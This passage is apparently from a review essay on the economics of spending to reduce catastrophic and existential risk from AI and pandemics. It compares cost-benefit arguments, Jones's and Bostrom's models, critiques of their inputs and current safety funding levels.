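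### Critics of the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not use any row of that table. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, using a reliable theory, or showing a good record. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and have the physics to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no similar event and no theory for extinction caused by AI.

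A good track record does not help either, in their view, because scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore keep an excellent record for a lifetime. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or take up forecasting.

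Ord made a milder version of this complaint in an online discussion of Shulman and Thornley's draft, pointing out that officials usually frown on speculative estimates that drive large spending decisions. Shulman and Thornley agreed that the speculation was a major problem, but replied that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. This is a fair reply to Ord, but it doesn't address the objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that the guesses are unbiased.

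The break-even figure helps a little, because an official need only decide whether the benefit exceeds 1 in 65,000, without estimating the exact probability. But someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would still reject the spending, and no track record could prove her wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That objection is stronger against a ban on releasing AI models openly, which is their example, than against a research budget that costs each American about $3 a year.

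For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley don't need such forecasts. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, a risk of roughly 1% a year. Cutler and Summers estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering that yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Biosecurity, the largest part of the package, costs about $30 billion a year. The benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, and the one-fifth cut in risk is again an assumption, but the case for biosecurity spending can rest on past pandemics, while the case for AI spending has no similar record to draw on.

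### What the spending would achieve

To support the 0.1-point cut, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of possible worlds, all consistent with what we know about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it. They admit that a full defence would take more space than a chapter allows, and that experts disagree about the likely effects of the measures against nuclear war.

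Ord's main objection, which Parson had earlier made to Posner, is that a government can buy only part of the package. In the low case, the package as a whole is worth 1.6 times its cost. But if the best half of the spending produced 80% of the cut in risk, the first $200 billion would buy benefits of $517 billion and the second $200 billion would buy only $129 billion. A government using cost-benefit analysis would fund only the first half.

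One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. In Shulman and Thornley's example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding safer research to the early-warning system lowers it by only another 0.25 points.

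Shulman and Thornley conceded in reply to Ord that a more detailed analysis would have to deal with this, but argued that with less cautious assumptions each measure would plausibly pass separately. They added a paragraph with more favourable figures. At a ratio of 20, the second $200 billion in the example above would be worth about eight times its cost, so the objection would be much weaker. But a critic who doubts the 0.1-point cut has no reason to accept a 0.5-point cut.

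Ord also pointed out that the case is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people and places a lower value on preventing each death, and he guessed that the package would fail there by a factor of about 25. With the value Britain currently uses for preventing a road death, about $3.1 million, and Shulman and Thornley's other low assumptions, the benefit to Britain would be about $57 billion, a seventh of the cost. With their preferred assumptions, the package would only just pass. Britain could still justify spending $10 billion on AI work alone if that work lowered the risk by about 0.018 percentage points, or 1 in 5,700.

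Countries could share the cost, because preventing a catastrophe benefits all of them. A 0.1-point cut in risk prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide, and the American calculation includes fewer than one in 27 of them. At the global average VSL calculated by Pega and colleagues, preventing those deaths is worth about $19 trillion, or $9.6 trillion after discounting at 7%, which is 24 times the cost of the package. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. Shulman and Thornley cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a counterexample. According to Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain from acting alone and gain more if others joined.

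### Equal risk and the VSL

The calculation gives everyone the same 5-in-9 chance of death, but few real disasters would spread the risk so evenly. A war between the United States and Russia would probably kill a larger share of Americans than of people in countries far from the fighting, while a rich country might protect its people better from a pandemic. The low case passes the cost-benefit test only if an American's chance of dying in Event C is at least 34%. If the disaster killed everyone, the benefit would rise from $646 billion to about $1.16 trillion.

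The reductions in risk are small enough for the VSL to work well. Before discounting, each American's reduction is valued at $3,850 in the low case and about $33,000 in the high case, where the risk falls by 0.28 percentage points. Even in the high case, the VSL would overstate by only 1% or 2% what a person with the earlier utility function would pay.

The limits of the wage evidence matter more, because a roofer's pay doesn't show what he would give up to avoid being the only one of his family to survive a disaster. Shulman and Thornley suggest using a higher value for deaths from famine or an engineered disease, by analogy with the cancer premium, because such deaths would be especially unpleasant. The evidence on cancer is little help in deciding how much higher that value should be.

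### Future generations and voters

Some longtermists argue that the future could contain an enormous number of people, that their lives would probably be good, and that it is better for more good lives to exist. Extinction would then be an overwhelming loss, even apart from the deaths it caused. Shulman and Thornley think acting on this argument would place too great a burden on people alive today. A government that followed it fully might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly risky fields, or build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new cures for diseases.

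They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. They object to Matheny's approach for the same reason. An advocate who counts all future lives, and then tells a government that the cost per life saved is below its usual threshold, is using a threshold that was never meant for that count. If governments funded everything that passed this test, most voters would find the total cost unacceptable.

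Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis. AI safety research and pandemic defences already pass a cost-benefit test because they protect people alive today, and spending beyond what the test justifies would lower existential risk much less. The main exception is refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, which would save too few present lives to pass. Shulman and Thornley would support these by also counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice has set some precedent by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

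The survey on the psychology of extinction suggests that this willingness may depend on what people have been thinking about, although its participants didn't have to pay anything. At first, only 23% of them judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

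Ord denies that concern for future generations has to lead to extreme demands. Someone can believe that all people matter equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens, just as people who care about foreigners don't conclude that their country should give everything away. He also objects to the word "unacceptable", because elected leaders may appeal to moral reasons that the public doesn't yet share, and people often admire them for it, as with the ending of slavery. If the difficulty is that voters would throw out a government that made such demands, Ord would call the policy infeasible instead.

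Shulman and Thornley replied that they didn't object to campaigning on behalf of future people and were targeting only the best-known longtermist argument. Other arguments might avoid extreme demands, but they don't establish how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth government funding. Shulman and Thornley kept the word "unacceptable" because they also think it would be wrong to impose costs far beyond what citizens are willing to bear. Ord agreed about extreme cases, such as halving incomes to lower the risk by one in a million, but doubted that any serious longtermist proposes them. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a chapter in the same book as Shulman and Thornley's, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) question the longtermist argument on different grounds, concluding that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective under standard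 models of population.

Ord seems right that the extreme policy is a weak point of comparison. His book suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on protecting humanity's future, while Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about 0.13% of GDP a year. Voters might well accept either amount. But Shulman and Thornley have not shown how much further the extra money would lower the risk, so the present-day benefits they calculate cannot by themselves justify the larger amount.

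## A model of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

Charles Jones asks how much should be spent on reducing AI risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley asked whether one package of measures would pass a cost-benefit test. In Jones's 2025 model, people give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. For most of the inputs he tries, he finds that they should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if they care nothing for future generations. That result depends on how well safety spending works, about which there is very little evidence, and on how the model counts the cost of ten years of spending.

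### Covid-19 as a starting point

Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade or two, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk might be worthwhile.

He calls the comparison limited, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. The 0.3% is also the death rate with precautions in place, whereas in March 2020 people were reacting to forecasts of a much higher rate, such as Imperial College London's. But age is a reason to spend more on AI risk than the comparison implies, since the average Covid victim lost far fewer years of life than the 40 or so that extinction would cost the average American.

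Another difference is who benefits. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 protected herself and her family first, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that spending to prevent extinction protects everyone on Earth, whoever pays. People may be less willing to pay for protection that everyone shares.

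The pandemic also supports a much smaller budget than the VSL does. If people would give up 4% of a year's GDP to avoid a 0.3% risk, they would proportionally give up about 13% to avoid a 1% risk. Jones uses the VSL to value avoiding the same 1% risk at $100,000 per person, which is about 116% of a year's GDP per head. Spread over ten years, the pandemic figure is 1.3% of GDP a year and the VSL figure is nearly 12%. Both amounts are large, but the VSL figure is about nine times the pandemic figure.

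### The three factors

The model has one person who stands for the whole country. She has an income *y* and spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, which leaves *c* to consume. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth *W* in utility. She chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*W*

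At the best level of spending, one more dollar costs her as much utility now as it gains her through a better chance of survival. This means *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*W*. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives

*x*/*c* = [−*x* *δ*′(*x*)/*δ*(*x*)] × *δ*(*x*) × [*W*/(*c* *u*′(*c*))]

The left side is what she spends on safety for each dollar she consumes. On the right, the first bracket is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the next term is the size of the risk, and the last bracket is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption.

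Jones puts a cautious number on each factor. He supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of itself, which would take a 1% risk to 0.9999%. With a risk of 1%, the product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On these numbers, spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. The risk has some outside support from surveys of experts, and the value of life has some from the VSL. Jones supports the 0.01 only by saying that it seems plausible.

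### A curve for the effect of spending

The response of risk to spending can't stay at 0.01 whatever the budget, so Jones assumes a curve. Let *R* be the risk if nobody spends anything, *f* the share of it that money could ever remove, and *k* the share of that removable part that would go if the country spent a full year's GDP. If people spend a share *s* of GDP for *T* years, the remaining risk is

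*R*(1 − *f*) + *R* *f* (1 − *k*)<sup>*sT*</sup>

In the baseline, *R* is 1%, *f* and *k* are both one half, and *T* is ten years. Spending can then remove at most half of the risk. Spending one year's GDP removes half of that part, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%.

Jones reduces the value of life a little, because a forty-year-old will have only thirty of her forty years left when the danger arrives. With a discount rate of about 1% a year, 180 years of consumption become about 122. If *V* is this figure and risk aversion is 2, as in the earlier models, the best share satisfies

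(1 − *k*)<sup>−*sT*</sup> = −*T* ln(1 − *k*) × *f* *R* *V* × (1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup>

At baseline values this becomes 2<sup>10*s*</sup> = 4.2(1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup>, and both sides are about 3 when *s* is 15.8%. Each of the other rows below changes one input.

| Inputs | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
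| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove four-fifths of it | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
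| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend is lower than in the baseline if spending is either more or less effective. Large sums aren't worth spending if they barely reduce the risk, and if spending is very effective, a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction. In the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a forty-year-old, which has the same effect as tripling the value of life.

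To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations. Each drew its inputs at random, with every value in a range equally likely. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, *k* from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%.

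### When the best amount is zero

As *s* rises, the left side of the equation for the best share rises and the right side falls. When *s* is zero, the left side is 1. If the right side starts below 1, the two can never meet, and even the first dollar of safety spending costs more than it is worth. Jones simplifies the condition by replacing −ln(1 − *k*) with *k*, so the best amount is zero when

*k* *T* × *f* *R* *V* < 1

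The second part, *f* *R* *V*, is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline it is about 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. The first part is 0.5 × 10, or 5, so the product is 3 and spending is worthwhile.

If the risk is 0.1% and nothing else changes, people would pay only 6% of a year's GDP to remove the part of the risk that can be removed. The product falls to 0.3, so they should spend nothing. Without Jones's simplification, the product is 0.42, and spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' figure of about 0.05% a decade, along with Jones's other inputs, would therefore spend nothing.

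### Counting ten years of cost

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per American, and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per death, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of what it costs. An agency that used the same VSL in a regulatory impact analysis would reject the programme.

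The cause seems to be a mismatch in units of time. The model treats the ten years as one period, so one unit of consumption is ten years' worth. The value of remaining life should be about 12 of these units, but Jones enters about 122, which is the value in years of consumption. His rough calculation for the 1% risk avoids the problem because he spreads the $100,000 over two decades to get about 5% of GDP a year.

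Charging for all ten years divides the right side of the equation by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The next table compares the two versions, with the other inputs at their baseline values. The 5% risk is the lower of the two median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. The table assumes that all of that risk falls within the decade.

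| Risk of extinction over the decade | Jones's equation | Charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.39% (AI experts in the 2022 tournament) | 5.6% | 0 |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2.9% (concerned group in the adversarial collaboration) | 27% | 2.3% |
| 5% (median AI researcher in the survey) | 33% | 8.3% |

With the full cost included, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and no spending is worthwhile unless the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The simulations use the same equation, so the best spending would also be zero in well over a third of the runs. In the rough product, 1.8% becomes the share of a single year's GDP, or about 0.18% a year for a decade. That is still around $56 billion a year.

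The spending doesn't pay for itself on Jones's baseline curve because the curve assumes that money reduces the risk very little. The right budget could still be large if money is more effective than that. At a VSL of $10 million, spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion and breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points, from 1% to 0.91%. On Jones's curve, it lowers the risk by about 0.03 points. Someone who thinks the same money could remove a tenth of the risk should support it.

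### How well safety spending works

In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify $100 billion of spending, about a third of 1% of GDP, but says the argument is incomplete on how effective mitigation would be. Spending $100 billion a year for a decade would have to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points to break even. On the baseline curve, it would lower the risk by about a third of that amount.

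Other economists assume that safety research is far more effective. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the extra effort early on, cuts this to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Giving up a small part of one company's output therefore removes about a third or more of the risk, while spending a full year of American GDP removes a quarter in Jones's baseline.

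Gan has not measured this effect either. He fits his model to a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as a scenario built from judgments about risk. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calculates that a company putting all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the danger, but describes the productivity of safety research as unknown.

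The shape of Jones's curve matters as well as its height. He assumes that the first billion dollars reduces the risk only slightly more than the thousandth billion. If researchers tackle the most promising problems first, early spending should do much more. On the baseline curve, $10 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0001 points, a fourteenth of what Shulman and Thornley's AI programme needs to break even. Their case for a small budget and Jones's case for a huge one therefore rest on different beliefs about how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk.

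Jones's curve also assumes that spending never increases the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asks how much risk reduction Jones assumes per dollar, and worries that a government spending $100 billion a year could leave the world in more danger than spending nothing would. People who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. This is a reason to doubt that a very large budget could be spent well at short notice, but it is only a weak objection to a budget that grows as researchers learn what works.

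Safety spending is also hard to separate from the pace of AI development. Jones treats AI's progress as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. The economist Lashkari observes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. Their cost would then include delayed or lost benefits from AI, which the model leaves out.

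### Where the other inputs come from

Jones chose the inputs for the simulations, so the 65.1% is not the probability that a country should spend at least 1% of GDP. If he lets the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average best share rises from 8.1% to 20.7%, and the share of runs that give zero falls from 33.1% to 12.8%. Counting one future generation has a similar effect, raising the average to 18.4%. A sceptic could just as easily lower the results by assuming smaller risks. Drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% makes a risk above 1% as likely as one below it, and hardly any runs have a risk as low as one in 10,000.

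Jones's 1% is well below the researchers' median of 5%, so it isn't an alarmist choice. But Lashkari doubts that the survey is a reliable guide in either direction. People tend to overstate small probabilities, and their answers depend on how a question is framed. Critics also complain that the survey's organisers and funders already believed in the danger. Lashkari also suggests that people may dislike not knowing the odds, as well as disliking the risk itself. A government with that attitude would give more weight to the higher estimates.

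The model includes only one kind of catastrophe, the death of everyone. Lashkari lists others that need not kill anybody, such as permanent mass unemployment or a small group's seizure of economic and political power. Jones's figures omit the benefits of preventing these.

### One person standing for a country

Because a single person decides in the model, everyone pays the same share and nobody relies on others to pay. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and suggests reading the model as a national government acting for its citizens. On that reading, the size of the country matters a great deal. If a country has a tenth of America's output but the same income per head and the same risk, each 1% of its GDP buys a tenth as much safety. The 4.2 in the baseline equation becomes 0.42, and the country should spend nothing by itself. Even on Jones's own accounting,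 a country acting alone needs about a quarter of America's output before any spending is worthwhile.

Even a large country has a reason to wait for others to spend first. If other governments together spent the equivalent of 10% of American GDP a year, they would halve the removable risk, and the best level of American spending would fall from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. Chevalier adds that if the United States slowed its own AI development to reduce the risk, poorer countries might speed theirs up to capture the economic gains.

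She compares Jones's figures with what governments spend on deflecting asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She puts the yearly risk of an impact fatal to all or much of the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk of death for each of 340 million Americans by 1.2 in 100,000, preventing about 4,100 expected deaths. The programme cost roughly $3 billion, so the government acted as though preventing an American death was worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for a death ten years from now.

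This estimate is probably too low. Nearly half of Chevalier's risk comes from asteroids big enough to destroy a city but too small to kill every American. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below any official VSL. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

Chevalier offers two explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a lot but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. The second seems more likely, because 60% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority. AI risk should be harder to judge than asteroid risk, since astronomers can count asteroids. Low spending in the past is evidence of what voters will tolerate, not of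 how much they value their safety.

### The same money could save lives more cheaply

Another comment on the forum post compares Jones's $10 million per life with the cost of saving a life through charities in poor countries, which can be about $5,000. The same money could save about 2,000 times as many people there, with far more certainty.

Part of this objection comes from treating a value as a cost. The $10 million is the most worth spending to prevent an American death, but AI safety work could prevent one for much less. If lives count equally everywhere, a $10 billion programme would need to prevent 2 million expected deaths to match the charities, by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. That target is demanding, at about sixteen times the reduction that Shulman and Thornley's AI programme needs to break even. A donor who wants to save as many people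 as possible and doubts that AI safety work can meet it has good reason to give to the charities instead.

Jones instead considers what Americans should spend to protect themselves, using the dollar values their government already places on preventing deaths when it regulates roads and drinking water. The objection would apply equally to almost every American safety rule, since preventing a road death at $14.2 million also costs thousands of times more than saving a child from malaria. The charities also could not absorb budgets of this size at the same price. At $5,000 a life, $310 billion would save 62 million people a year, about as many as die worldwide from all causes.

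### What people spend now

Donors spend far less than any of these amounts. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists the main philanthropic funders, add up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and a few grants appear twice. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

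Donations are only part of the spending. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and research programmes. AI companies also pay for safety work. Anthropic estimated that such work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total computing bill at close to $40 billion a year. Six per cent of that is $2.4 billion. This figure is too high for safety computing alone, because part of the bill pays for serving customers, but it also leaves out researchers' salaries.

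| Yearly amount | $ billion | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety donations, 2025 | 0.55 | 0.002% |
| AI safety donations expected in 2026 | 1.8 | 0.006% |
| Anthropic's computing for safety work, at most | 2.4 | 0.008% |
| Amount Jones calls straightforward to justify | 100 | 0.3% |
| Least he recommends in most simulations | 310 | 1% |
| Average of his simulations | 2,500 | 8.1% |
| His baseline | 4,900 | 15.8% |

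Even if donors, governments and companies together spend $10 billion a year worldwide, that is a thirtieth of 1% of American GDP and less than a fifth of the $56 billion a year that the rough product gives after correcting for the ten years. Jones's claim that people spend too little therefore survives the correction if 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches the same conclusion from a different calculation, in which a planner who put the danger at only about 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. But that is the value of removing the risk completely, and no one is offering a way to do that.

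US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Spending 1% of GDP on safety would slightly exceed that amount, and the $100 billion would be about a third of it. That share is close to the one proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, cited by Gan, who want at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. In an interview with Gilson, he compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not remove the danger. Private giving could grow quickly without a tax. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the head of Coefficient Giving expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic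 and OpenAI list their shares. That money would go to causes of every kind, and the total would be about an eighth of 1% of GDP.

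## Counting the benefits of AI on the same scale

A government can pay for safety research without slowing AI down, but a pause or a strict licensing rule delays AI's benefits. If those include new medicines, some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. An analyst who values the lives of people alive today has to count those deaths as well as the ones a catastrophe would cause, and the total can favour faster AI.

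### How much risk faster growth is worth

Before he studied safety budgets, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The paper became a journal article in 2024. In its first model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones made up for illustration. The best time to stop is when

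value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10. Jones puts the left side at 6 for Americans today, about the same ratio that he and his co-authors used for Covid-19. The ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on risk aversion, *η*. With log utility (*η* = 1), consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes forty years and brings the total risk to 33%. With *η* = 2, the ratio reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With *η* = 3, the total risk is 2%.

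If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side falls to 5, and the average American should never start using the AI, even with log utility. But with *η* at 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption, so she would still want to use it for a while.

Jones's second model has a single decision, whether to use AI. Using it either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In some versions it also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

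| What AI brings if it goes well | *η* just above 1 | *η* = 2 | *η* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

### Why longer life matters more than income

The column for an *η* of 2 shows why. With today's consumption set at 1, yearly utility is 7 − 1/*C*, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. Jones discounts future utility at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the 1% death rate lowers the weight on each later year by about another 1%. The weighted utility of all future years without AI adds up to 325 units.

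Utility can never rise above 7 a year, so even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350. Growth of 10% raises it to about 342. Halving the death rate while growth stays at 2% raises it to 438, enough to justify a 26% risk. Someone who already lives comfortably gains much more from extra years of life than from extra consumption.

The size of the medical benefit is an assumption, and no single cure would double life expectancy. If AI raised growth to 10% but cut the death rate by only a tenth, the largest acceptable risk would be about 10%. The acceptable risk also depends on the discount rate, and the 29% in the table falls to 18% if people alive today discount their own future at 3% a year.

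Jones points out that his calculation leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, so it includes no catastrophe-aversion premium.

### Adding a pause, and growth without AI

In Jones's first model, economic growth stops when people stop using AI. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, lets the economy keep growing at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. AI then offers less of an advantage. In one case, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another, AI is no longer worth using.

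Houlden also tests a six-month pause before society uses an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He supposes that safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% in some cases and lowers it by around 0.4% in others. It helps only when extra consumption loses value slowly as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. When extra consumption loses value quickly, people use the AI only briefly, so they gain less from making each year safer. Houlden's original calculation of the best pause length contained an error, and his corrected code supports pausing in some cases where the first version did not.

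In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much more cautious results than Jones. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with growth of up to 40% a year after one, and do not count longer lives as a benefit of AI. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner with log utility would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With *η* at 1.5, the limit is 0.28%. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, apparently by mistake, since the table beside it lists 0.0028 as a fraction.) With *η* at 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

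These limits are so low mainly because the model values life by how far above subsistence people live, and its results match a world where people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With *η* at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If subsistence is set high enough to make a year of life worth six years of consumption, the 0.28% figure rises to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore hard to reconcile with any official VSL. The same utility function probably also inflates the large sums the model's planner would pay to remove the risk.

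### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that humanity should protect its long-term future from extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and asks when they would benefit most from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

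His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Here too, discounting makes a big difference, lowering the 97% limit to 44% at a rate of 3% a year.

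A society that can wait has a different choice, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress. A yearly fall of 10% means 10% of the remaining risk, so a 20% risk becomes 18% after a year. The figures below include no discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
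|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5%, because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it reaches 18.6%.

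But a 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the next few years. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of humanity. At that rate, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. If it starts at 20%, this takes 11 years instead of eight months. The right delay for his model is between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, his short delays depend heavily on a simplifying assumption that sets the death rate at about three times its current level.

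Bostrom also tries a version with a 3% discount rate, a better quality of life after the launch, and a declining value for each extra year of life. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best policy in this version is to wait 8.4 years and then launch, when the risk is about 21%.

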